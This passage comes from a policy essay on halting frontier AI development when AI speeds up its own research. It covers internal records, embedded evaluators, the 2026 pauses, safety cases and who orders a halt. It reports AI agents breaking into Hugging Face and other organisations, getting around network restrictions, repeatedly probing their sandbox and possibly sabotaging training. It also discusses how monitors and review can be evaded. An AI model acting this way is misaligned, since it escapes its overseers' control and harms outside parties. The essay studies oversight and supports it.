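| Before internal use | A dangerous ability, before staff give the model research work | Later changes to its tools, permissions or number of agents |
| At checkpoints | A large gain during training, before the run ends | The effect on research of models already in use |

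By testing at all three points, a developer could track the abilities of every large model from the middle of training onwards, whether or not it planned to release the model. It could then keep a model that was too capable out of its research. Such testing would be monitoring inside the training pipeline, and it would have covered Models 2, 3 and 4 before they did any work.

Developers learn little from evaluation before release about what happens after a model passes. Suppose a model passes in January. By June the developer is running ten times as many agents on it, lets them merge code without a person's approval, and has given them more compute for experiments. Research may now be moving much faster, but nobody has run a new test because there is no new model. Several models that each pass could also together produce an acceleration that none of them could produce alone.

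A policy could require a new test whenever a model's tools or permissions change substantially, and could require testing the agents with the same software and computing budget that staff use. These tests would detect more of what the agents can do, but would not show how much of the research the agents had done or whether the people who approved the work had understood it.

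## What to record inside the training pipeline, and who checks it

Someone has to examine the developer's own records to find out how much of the research was done by AI agents and whether the people who approved it understood it. Much of the raw material already exists, because computing clusters log jobs and code repositories log changes. But *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found no systematic reporting by frontier developers of how much of their research AI does, how much computing goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic's automation index covers only part of this.

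The paper also introduces a taxonomy of the activities that contribute to self-improvement. A developer needs a fixed classification of this kind to compare one month with the next. For a halting threshold, the most important distinction is between doing the work and deciding what work to do. Several laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code, but according to Sarma and colleagues, no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. A log should therefore record separately who proposed each piece of work and who carried it out.

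### Six records to keep

| Record | What the developer logs | How often | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment computing | Chip-hours for each job, who proposed it and who started it | Every job, with weekly totals | How much of the research does AI direct? |
| Changes to training code, data and reward signals | Author, approver, time of approval and time of taking effect | Every change | Does a person still decide what shapes the next model? |
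| Agents | Number at work, and what they may read, change, start or approve | Daily count, plus every change in permissions | Has AI gained capacity or authority without a new model? |
| Efficiency gains | Training compute saved by each adopted improvement, and who had the idea | At each adoption, with monthly totals | How much of an acceleration comes from AI? |
| Checkpoint scores | Results on a fixed set of research tasks | Weekly during each large training run | How capable will the next model be? |
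| Human review | Hours spent per change, and the share of planted errors caught | Weekly | Do the approvals mean anything? |

A reward signal is the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase, so a small change to the signal can alter how the next model behaves.

Several of these records follow from four minimum measures that *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Two of the measures are that, by the time agents automate most of its research and engineering, a developer should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power.

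Clymer and colleagues fear that an agent could sabotage training data or a safety experiment. If the developer discovers such sabotage months later, the log of changes shows what else the agent wrote and which models trained on it.

To detect misuse of computing power, staff can compare the hours that chips ran with the hours that logged jobs account for. A large difference could mean that a person or an AI agent has started a training run without permission. This comparison won't reveal a logged job that does something other than its stated purpose, so staff also need to check what a sample of jobs did.

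The other two measures apply by the time agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities. The paper defines this as the point when agents could reach those capabilities quickly (within a year, for example), using less than 100 times the computing that frontier developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people. By then a developer should rapidly tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. It should also be secure enough to stop well-resourced attackers, its own staff or the AI itself from taking its critical software.

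Clymer and colleagues describe these thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action, and propose no metric for dramatic acceleration. They consider agents to be doing most of the research if losing them would hurt productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. A company would not lay off half its researchers to test this, but it could learn something by having a few teams work without agents for a week. They also say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that started when the paper appeared in April 2025 would not have finished preparing most of them by the end of 2026.

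### One invented month

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. The alarm levels below are therefore invented, like the other figures.

| Entry | Last month | This month | Alarm level | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment computing that AI proposed | 18% | 22% | Above 25% | No |
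| Chip-hours that match no logged job | 0.4% | 0.5% | Above 1% | No |
| Changes to training code, data and reward signals | 6,000 | 12,000 | None | No |
| Changes that took effect before a person approved them | 0 | 3 | Any | Yes |
| Agents at work, on average | 8,000 | 9,000 | Up 50% in a month | No |
| Agents that can start a training run alone | 0 | 0 | Any | No |
| Combined efficiency gain | 1.12x | 1.17x | Above 1.15x for three months | No |
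| Share of that gain from AI's ideas | 38% | 56% | Above 50% | Yes |
| Latest checkpoint score | 31% | 36% | 45% | No |
| Human review per change | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | Below 10 minutes | Yes |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 | Fewer than 14 | Yes |

The entries on human review are the most worrying. Reviewers spent 1,500 hours on 6,000 changes last month and 1,200 hours on 12,000 changes this month, so the average time per change fell from 15 minutes to six. The number of agents rose by only an eighth, so counting agents would have done little to reveal the problem. Reviewers also caught only 11 of 20 planted errors this month. If they still caught 85%, as they did last month, a result that low would occur only about once in 750 months. The shorter review time alone wouldn't show that review had got worse, since better tools might let a person check a change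 properly in six minutes.

Suppose three of 12,000 changes took effect before anyone approved them. Two repaired a data filter, and a person approved both the next morning. The third changed how a reward signal scored half-finished tasks, and two training runs used it before anyone noticed. Even though so few changes lacked prior approval, the developer needs to find out how the reward signal could change without it and whether the two resulting models behave differently.

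The alarm on AI's ideas is less certain. The developer adopted four improvements this month. People proposed two, which made training 1.04 and 1.03 times as efficient, and AI proposed two, which made it 1.06 and 1.03 times as efficient. These gains multiply, so the combined gain is 1.17x. An analyst divides the credit by adding up the logarithms of the gains, and AI's two ideas account for 56% of the total. Without the 1.06x improvement, AI's share would have been only 30%. Because a single idea caused the alarm, the developer should wait for more data before concluding that AI now drives its progress.

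The same entry gives a rough measure of speed. A gain of 1.17x every month would make training about 6.5 times as efficient in a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.7 times as fast as the threefold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration.

The source of an idea also isn't quite the same as the cause of the gain. A person might have thought of the AI's idea a week later, and people's ideas may have worked only because agents ran hundreds of experiments to refine them. The share could be too high or too low, so an assessor would need to interview the researchers as well as read the log.

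The checkpoint score, the entry most like a pre-release test, was well below its alarm level. All four alarms came from how the developer was using its models.

### Reports by the developer itself

Only the developer can produce these records every day, so any scheme depends on the developer's staff to keep them. The weakness is that the developer also chooses what to publish. The company in the example could truthfully announce that people had approved more than 99.9% of changes before they took effect, without disclosing that the approvals had become much less reliable. Anthropic's statement in August that its speedup was less than a factor of 2 had a similar flaw.

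Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, present proposals from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They ask for disclosure in five areas:

- the science of AI progress in general
- AI's ability to automate particular research tasks
- each company's progress towards automating its research
- how the company manages the risks, and any incidents
- the documents that describe how its models should behave.

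They generally want this information to be public, with some sensitive details going only to the US government. But they would have Congress require companies to disclose only their risk management, incidents and documents about model behaviour, and have it protect whistleblowers. Companies would share the rest voluntarily. That would include most of the figures in the invented record, which concern progress towards automation, so a developer could stop publishing them as it approached its threshold. A company that commits to a halting threshold should therefore commit to publishing the figures that show how close it is.

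### Assessors who visit

Outside assessors can compare a developer's claims with its records. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined risks from the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had received before. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. Assessors who regularly visit several companies can also compare them by the same standard.

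These visits involve little staff time for how much they have to cover. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studying Anthropic's acceleration. Over 11 weeks, that is roughly half a year's work for one person.

Investigators at OpenAI had even less time. After the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said these agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A monthly record would reduce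 this problem, because investigators could start with the entries that had raised alarms and check those against the raw logs.

Records can't remove the delay between visits. In the invented month, a team arriving half a year later could still have discovered the change to the reward signal, but by then agents running on the affected models might have helped build the next model.

### Evaluators who stay

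An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with continuing access to its internal data. Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have kept these promises to very different degrees.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving the outside evaluator METR employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information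 with METR as they would with alignment colleagues. This arrangement is separate from the 11-week study.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about a complete audit, but six people could check a monthly record against samples of the raw logs and question the reviewers while they still remember the changes.

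OpenAI's programme is more limited. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company named four assessors, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
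- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these tasks measures how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. They could reveal a model that sabotages its successor, but probably not that well-behaved models had doubled the pace of progress. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge.

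Critics also object to the limits on assessors' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all (NPR report reproduced in HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

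### Access, independence and redaction

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its view of what assessors need. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Privacy matters because an employee might not criticise the review process in front of a manager. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also quotes METR as wanting access to code and infrastructure, including training code, "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

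Good records also matter because Apollo can't publish something it learned from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a researcher says that reviewers now approve changes without reading them. If OpenAI kept a log of review times and planted errors that Apollo could see, Apollo could verify the claim itself. Without such a log, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

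Independence is harder to secure, because developers choose who assesses them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. Even an unpaid assessor such as METR may want to be invited back, and a company can favour assessors it expects to be friendly. thezvi cites press reports that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Requiring someone other than the developer to choose the assessor would help more than a ban on shareholdings alone.

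METR's embedded team has better redaction terms than METR had for the 11-week study, when Anthropic could remove anything non-public. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings about risks, incidents and practices, and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic withheld. But Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

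The right to describe what a report leaves out is valuable even when the evidence stays secret, because it lets readers see how heavily a conclusion depends on evidence they can't check. In its November report, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI.

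Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, asking assessors to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible so that readers don't have to trust the assessors' judgement on difficult scientific questions. This also lets outsiders evaluate the assessors, since they can't tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one if they see only the verdict. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. For a halting threshold, a reasonable minimum would be to publish the monthly figures, the definitions behind them and the method the assessor used to check them.

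### Government access

A government can demand records that a developer would rather keep private, and it can pass a law giving its inspectors the right to return. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments continuously evaluate models in internal use and interview or survey technical staff. They add that governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly. When they wrote, in April 2025, the British and American AI institutes tested models only before external release.

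Two bills in Congress would partly do this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, much as California's law does at state level. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research. These reports would come closer to a warning of self-improvement, but a report of one model's ability wouldn't show how fast the company was progressing.

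A government can also use the courts. California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says show a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but usually long after the events, so it is of little use to someone deciding whether training should continue next week.

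Officials may also lack the expertise to interpret the logs, and a hostile government could misuse them. An embedded evaluator who had to notify an official about specified alarms would reduce both problems, because the government would receive a short, checked report and request the raw logs only when needed.

### Secrets, rivals and targets

Developers have reason to protect some of this information. According to CNA, negotiations with evaluators have repeatedly stalled over information that is both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. In the invented record, the details of the four efficiency gains would be the most valuable to a competitor, but the developer can publish the total without them. An evaluator who has to see the methods can handle them under strict rules. METR (2026), for example, sorts what it receives into six levels of confidentiality and keeps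 the most restricted information from most of its own staff.

Publishing even a total could speed up rivals, because a competitor that learned how much AI's ideas had contributed might give its own agents more computing power. Fist and colleagues think the commercial and geopolitical concerns are manageable, because most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already know the general technical trends. They argue that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial sensitivity, though they would keep some cutting-edge breakthroughs confidential. Where a precise figure might help a rival, a developer could publish a range, such as 40–60%, and immediately give its evaluators the exact value.

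Secrecy also slows safety work. Cotra observes that competitors learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately is socially and legally difficult. A company that published how it plants errors to test its reviewers could help other companies supervise their agents without revealing how to train a better model.

Another objection is that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to hit a target. If managers demand ten minutes of review per change, reviewers can leave the window open for ten minutes while they do something else. They would meet the target, but this wouldn't help them catch planted errors. Pairing a measure that is easy to manipulate with a harder one makes this kind of cheating visible.

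Staff could also relabel an AI's ideas as their own. To check for this, an evaluator can pick entries at random and ask the people involved how each idea arose. If staff had mislabelled 10% of the entries, a check of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled entry. The evaluator would still have to recognise the false label, which is easier with access to the agents' transcripts.

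Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. Checkpoint scores could become unreliable in the same way if the tasks, or close copies of them, entered the training data. An outside evaluator should therefore hold some of the tasks and regularly replace a portion of them, keeping enough old ones to compare scores over time.

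None of these checks would detect work that a developer left out of the log, for example by running its agents on rented computers. An evaluator can look for such work by comparing the logged chip-hours with the company's bills for chips, cloud services and electricity. The bills are harder to falsify than the log because the suppliers have their own copies.

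## What a halt stops, who orders it and when it ends

Once the records show that a developer has crossed its threshold, someone has to decide which work stops, and OpenAI's framework does not settle this. The decision matters because AI can keep improving AI through any work that the halt does not cover.

### From one training run to all research

| Scope of the halt | What stops | What keeps running |
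|---|---|---|
| New frontier training runs | Pretraining of the next large model | Experiments, reinforcement learning on existing models, internal use |
| Reinforcement learning only | The training in which models learn to act as agents | Pretraining, other experiments, internal use |
| Internal use of the strongest model for AI research | The newest model's work on its successor | Research by people and weaker models |
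| AI-directed experiments above a compute limit | Large experiments that an agent proposed or started | Small experiments, and large ones that people direct |
| All capability research | Everything meant to make models more capable | Safety and security work, service to customers |

A halt on new frontier runs is the easiest to define. Anthropic did something like it in the autumn, when it postponed its next pretraining run. But experiments, which by one estimate took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, could continue during such a halt, and their results would accumulate. If research makes training three times as efficient each year, a run delayed by six months would be 1.7 times as efficient as it would have been without the delay, or three times as efficient if research moves at twice that pace. The developer would therefore recover part of the lost time as soon as it restarted.

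Stopping only reinforcement learning makes sense after a security incident, because that is the stage of training where models practise using tools and pursuing goals over many steps. It does less to limit self-improvement, because the developer can keep pretraining new models and its existing agents can keep doing research.

A ban on using the strongest model for AI research interrupts the loop more directly, although staff would switch to the previous model. Anthropic's reported productivity gains work out to about 9% for each point on Epoch's capability index. At that rate, switching to a model six points weaker would cut productivity by about 40%. The true loss is probably smaller, because the reported gains are probably overstated.

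The developer would also have to define AI research. Anthropic tried to do this for its customers in June 2026. According to the system card that Willison quotes, safeguards in Claude Fable 5 would, without telling the user, make the model less effective at tasks such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it backed down after researchers objected strongly. Such requests are a large part of the work inside a developer, so a similar filter would be far more disruptive there.

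A compute limit on AI-directed experiments is simpler to apply because staff can read the size of a job from the log. The limit has to cover total compute as well as each job. If it were only 10,000 chip-hours per experiment, an agent could still use 180,000 by running twenty experiments of 9,000 each. The limit also has to fall over time, since better methods get the same result from fewer chip-hours. An experiment over the limit could also become permitted if a researcher adopted the agent's proposal as their own.

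A halt on all capability research closes most of these routes but has the greatest downsides. Even then, it is unclear what counts as capability research. For example, a developer needs better classifiers to monitor its agents, and the methods that improve a classifier may also improve the next model.

### Redirecting work instead of stopping it

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress would rather redirect resources than leave them idle. They want thresholds specified for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A developer that exceeded one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster.

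This would cost a developer less than a halt, because its chips and staff would stay busy and wider use would bring in revenue. It would also partly answer the objection that stopping delays new medicines. But safety researchers might not have enough good experiments to use all the extra computing. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July, and moving half of the rest to safety would raise that share to 53%, almost nine times as much. The company could use some of the chips to serve customers instead, but the extra revenue might later pay for more capability research.

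Incentives to redirect developers toward safety work would give them a reason to relabel their favourite projects as safety work. A company that expected to win the race might also pay a tax or give up a subsidy and carry on. Redirection therefore seems better suited to a warning level than to the point at which people may be losing control.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers interrupted their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI published the most about its pauses.

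| OpenAI's pause | What stopped | What continued | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | Frontier models running in research clusters with code execution or tools that could reach the internet | Work without those abilities | New controls, judged one workload at a time |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
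| Still in force on 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | OpenAI required more evidence of alignment and of working safeguards |
| 11 days, to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Proof that a network gap was closed, and further attack tests |

The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI, some research workloads resumed under the new controls and others needed further changes. The company also stopped internal use of one new model that summer after finding that it often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. OpenAI later restored limited access to the model.

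The same incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capability prompted the August pauses. OpenAI added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. In EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Sam Altman gives that progress as the reason for pausing and refers to a commitment to intervene when capabilities outpace safety work. This is as close as any of the pauses came to a self-improvement trigger, but the threshold OpenAI cited was for cybersecurity, and no measured rate of progress required it to stop.

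The hold on the largest run was the clearest test of whether OpenAI would delay its most valuable work. The company wanted evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs first. "More evidence of alignment" is a sensible condition, but outsiders could not tell how much evidence would be enough.

Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the sets of tasks and tools a model trains on) for several weeks. Lower-risk training could continue. The scope of Anthropic's pause depended on how dangerous the training task was, while OpenAI's depended mostly on how capable the model was. Both companies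 decided for themselves when to stop.

OpenAI's September pause was the widest. It began with one run, in which an agent got around a network restriction, and then extended to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for the most capable models, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). OpenAI did not publish a list of these models. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of them, which implies that OpenAI was training stronger models than the one it was about to release.

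Stopping the first run took longer than it should have. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A developer that plans to halt thousands of agents at once should therefore practise it.

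Before OpenAI resumed training and internal inference on 1 October, it sent teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used its strongest models for this testing, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so a halt on the most capable models may need an exception for the tests that would end it. The company had promised never to resume the run in which the incident took place.

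These pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt valuable work and survive, but they were short, and each involved a fault that engineers could look for and repair. After a self-improvement threshold is crossed, there may be no such fault, because every system could be working as designed while research moves too fast for people to follow.

### Safety cases as a condition for restarting

On 28 September, during the wider pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general condition, that a developer produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a method used in aviation and nuclear power. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as that a run will not cause serious harm, and divides it into narrower claims until it can support each one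 with evidence.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie such an argument to "a given context". If the context changes, for example because agents get new tools, the developer has to make it again. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment.

The September incident shows how a safety case can determine which runs to halt and when they can restart. OpenAI's safety case for the run depended on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, which also weakened the justification for any other run that relied on the same network controls and was a good reason to stop those runs too. Engineers could also tell from the failed assumption what they had to repair and test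 before restarting.

OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The operational practices that thezvi lists include "pre-mortems", in which staff set out in advance how a run might go wrong, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier state. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist have to approve the run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which that recognition blocks further training. They should store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

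However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment. A developer could satisfy them for every training run while its finished models took over more and more of its research. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

To restart after crossing a self-improvement threshold, a developer would need to argue for something different: that people will be able to understand and correct AI's contributions to research over, say, the next three months. With invented figures, it might have to show that

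- reviewers catch at least 17 of 20 planted errors at the current volume of changes
- no agent can start a training run or approve its own changes
- staff have stopped every research agent within an hour in an unannounced drill
- the models expected within three months will not exceed what the safeguards can handle.

The last claim is the hardest to support because it is a forecast, and a faster pace makes forecasts less reliable. The approval should therefore expire after the three months, so that the developer has to argue its case again with new measurements.

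Tests that find nothing are also weaker evidence than they appear. If 300 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if 30,000 agents made one attempt each, about 300 would succeed. OpenAI was careful to report only that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a more difficult route.

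Outside checks would help establish whether a developer has fixed known weaknesses, and a restart condition could require them before training resumes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

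### Who should decide

The people who order a halt need not be the ones who decide when it ends. It makes sense to let many people stop the work but to require broad agreement before it resumes, because a mistaken restart may be impossible to reverse if a model gets out of control. A mistaken halt wastes time and money, but the developer can reverse it.

A company's management knows the most about the work and can stop a misbehaving agent faster than anyone outside the company. OpenAI's 30-minute rule extends the power to pause to the safety, security and research staff who respond to alerts. But managers are poorly placed to decide when a long halt should end, because their company loses ground to competitors every week it lasts.

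Requiring several signatures helps only if the signatories think independently. Suppose each of OpenAI's three approvers would wrongly approve a run 30% of the time. All three would approve it 2.7% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but the figure could be close to 30% if they relied on the same documents and felt the same pressure from the chief executive. thezvi would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto as well, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

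A board can overrule or replace the managers. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of developers' policies as of 2025, reports that Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. It writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Such a committee is less involved in the product schedule than managers are, but it depends on them for much of its information.

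An outside body would have less reason to favour the developer. Discussing one developer's plan for a new market of private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could usefully settle common definitions, but it might hesitate to stop one of the three developers that created it.

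Governments can force a company to stop if it refuses. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails. thezvi notes that some people doubted the case on free-speech grounds. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry. A court could stop one company this way, but without an agreed threshold, the judge would have to decide how much risk is too much.

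OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also thinks companies' own policies may have to become widely mandated standards, with a role for auditors, governments or international bodies (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). A law could give inspectors the power to pause a training run and the developer a right to a quick appeal.

Each decision should probably go to whoever has the right information and the least reason to distort it. Staff would stop dangerous activity at once. An independent assessor would decide whether the company had crossed its threshold and whether it had met the restart condition. The government would enforce those decisions without making the technical judgement itself. Developers would dislike this, since a slow or overcautious assessor could make them fall behind competitors, so the law would have to set the assessor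 a deadline.

### Stopping while rivals continue

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause unilaterally in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had originally hoped that its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together. In its own assessment of why this had not worked, it gives three reasons:

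- Models reached a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests could no longer show that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. This made a weak case for asking others to act.
- Governments moved slowly and gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to achieve alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", and likely to require help from the national security community.

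The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The third reason explains why a company would not promise those safeguards on its own. It is a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because a company can stop its own training without anyone's help, though it can't make the pause useful by itself.

Whether a halt by one developer reduces the overall risk depends on how much it helps less careful rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer has a 70% chance of being first to build a dangerous system and a careless rival has a 30% chance. The chance of disaster is 5% if the careful developer is first and 20% if the rival is, so the overall risk is 9.5%. A halt would let the careful developer cut its 5% to 2%. If the halt also raises the rival's chance of being first to 50%, the overall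 risk rises to 11%. If the rival's chance rises only to 35%, the overall risk falls to 8.3%. A halt by one developer is therefore easiest to defend when it is short or that developer is well ahead.

If both developers halt, neither loses its position. If the rival uses the time to cut its figure from 20% to 8%, the overall risk falls to 3.8%. This is why people who disagree about lone halts often agree on coordination. Altman called for common safety standards in August while OpenAI paused alone. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies ask governments to pace frontier development. Fist and colleagues think the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this would speed up AI or endanger people. They favour preparing now, but are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

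In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei made a similar case, proposing embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic could commit on its own only to the first. The second may also run into competition law, since rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. When thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until a rival caught up, he asked it not to announce the delay, because of the legal concerns. A law that imposed the same delay on everyone would avoid the problem.

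Paul Christiano thinks AI developers should probably slow down now, before an emergency, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake when it matters most. In lectures he and Wiblin published in November, he estimates that developing AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry something like a 50% chance of an AI takeover. He sits on the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety, but he was speaking only for himself.

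The main argument against slowing down early is that it uses up lead time that might be more valuable later. A developer with a six-month lead could spend those months now, on models that people still mostly understand, or save them for much more dangerous models. Christiano's argument is stronger if institutions need practice and preparation before they can stop at all. OpenAI's failure to stop one run automatically is a small piece of evidence that they do. Testing the shutdown systems and agreeing on who decides would take only a modest slowdown, not the whole lead.

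President Trump opposes any slowdown. CBS News reported in September that he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also opposes one, and he has a financial interest in doing so because Nvidia earns most of its revenue from the chips that AI developers buy. The case against a halt could still be right, because if American developers stopped and Chinese developers did not, the United States could lose both its lead and its influence over how others build AI. Fist and colleagues respond by proposing to extend the lead so that American developers have more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

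Trump's opposition matters more than Huang's, because a federal halt would need the government's support. Without it, the options are state laws, court orders and agreements among companies. Each would leave out some developers, perhaps including the least careful. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's approach in the same week.
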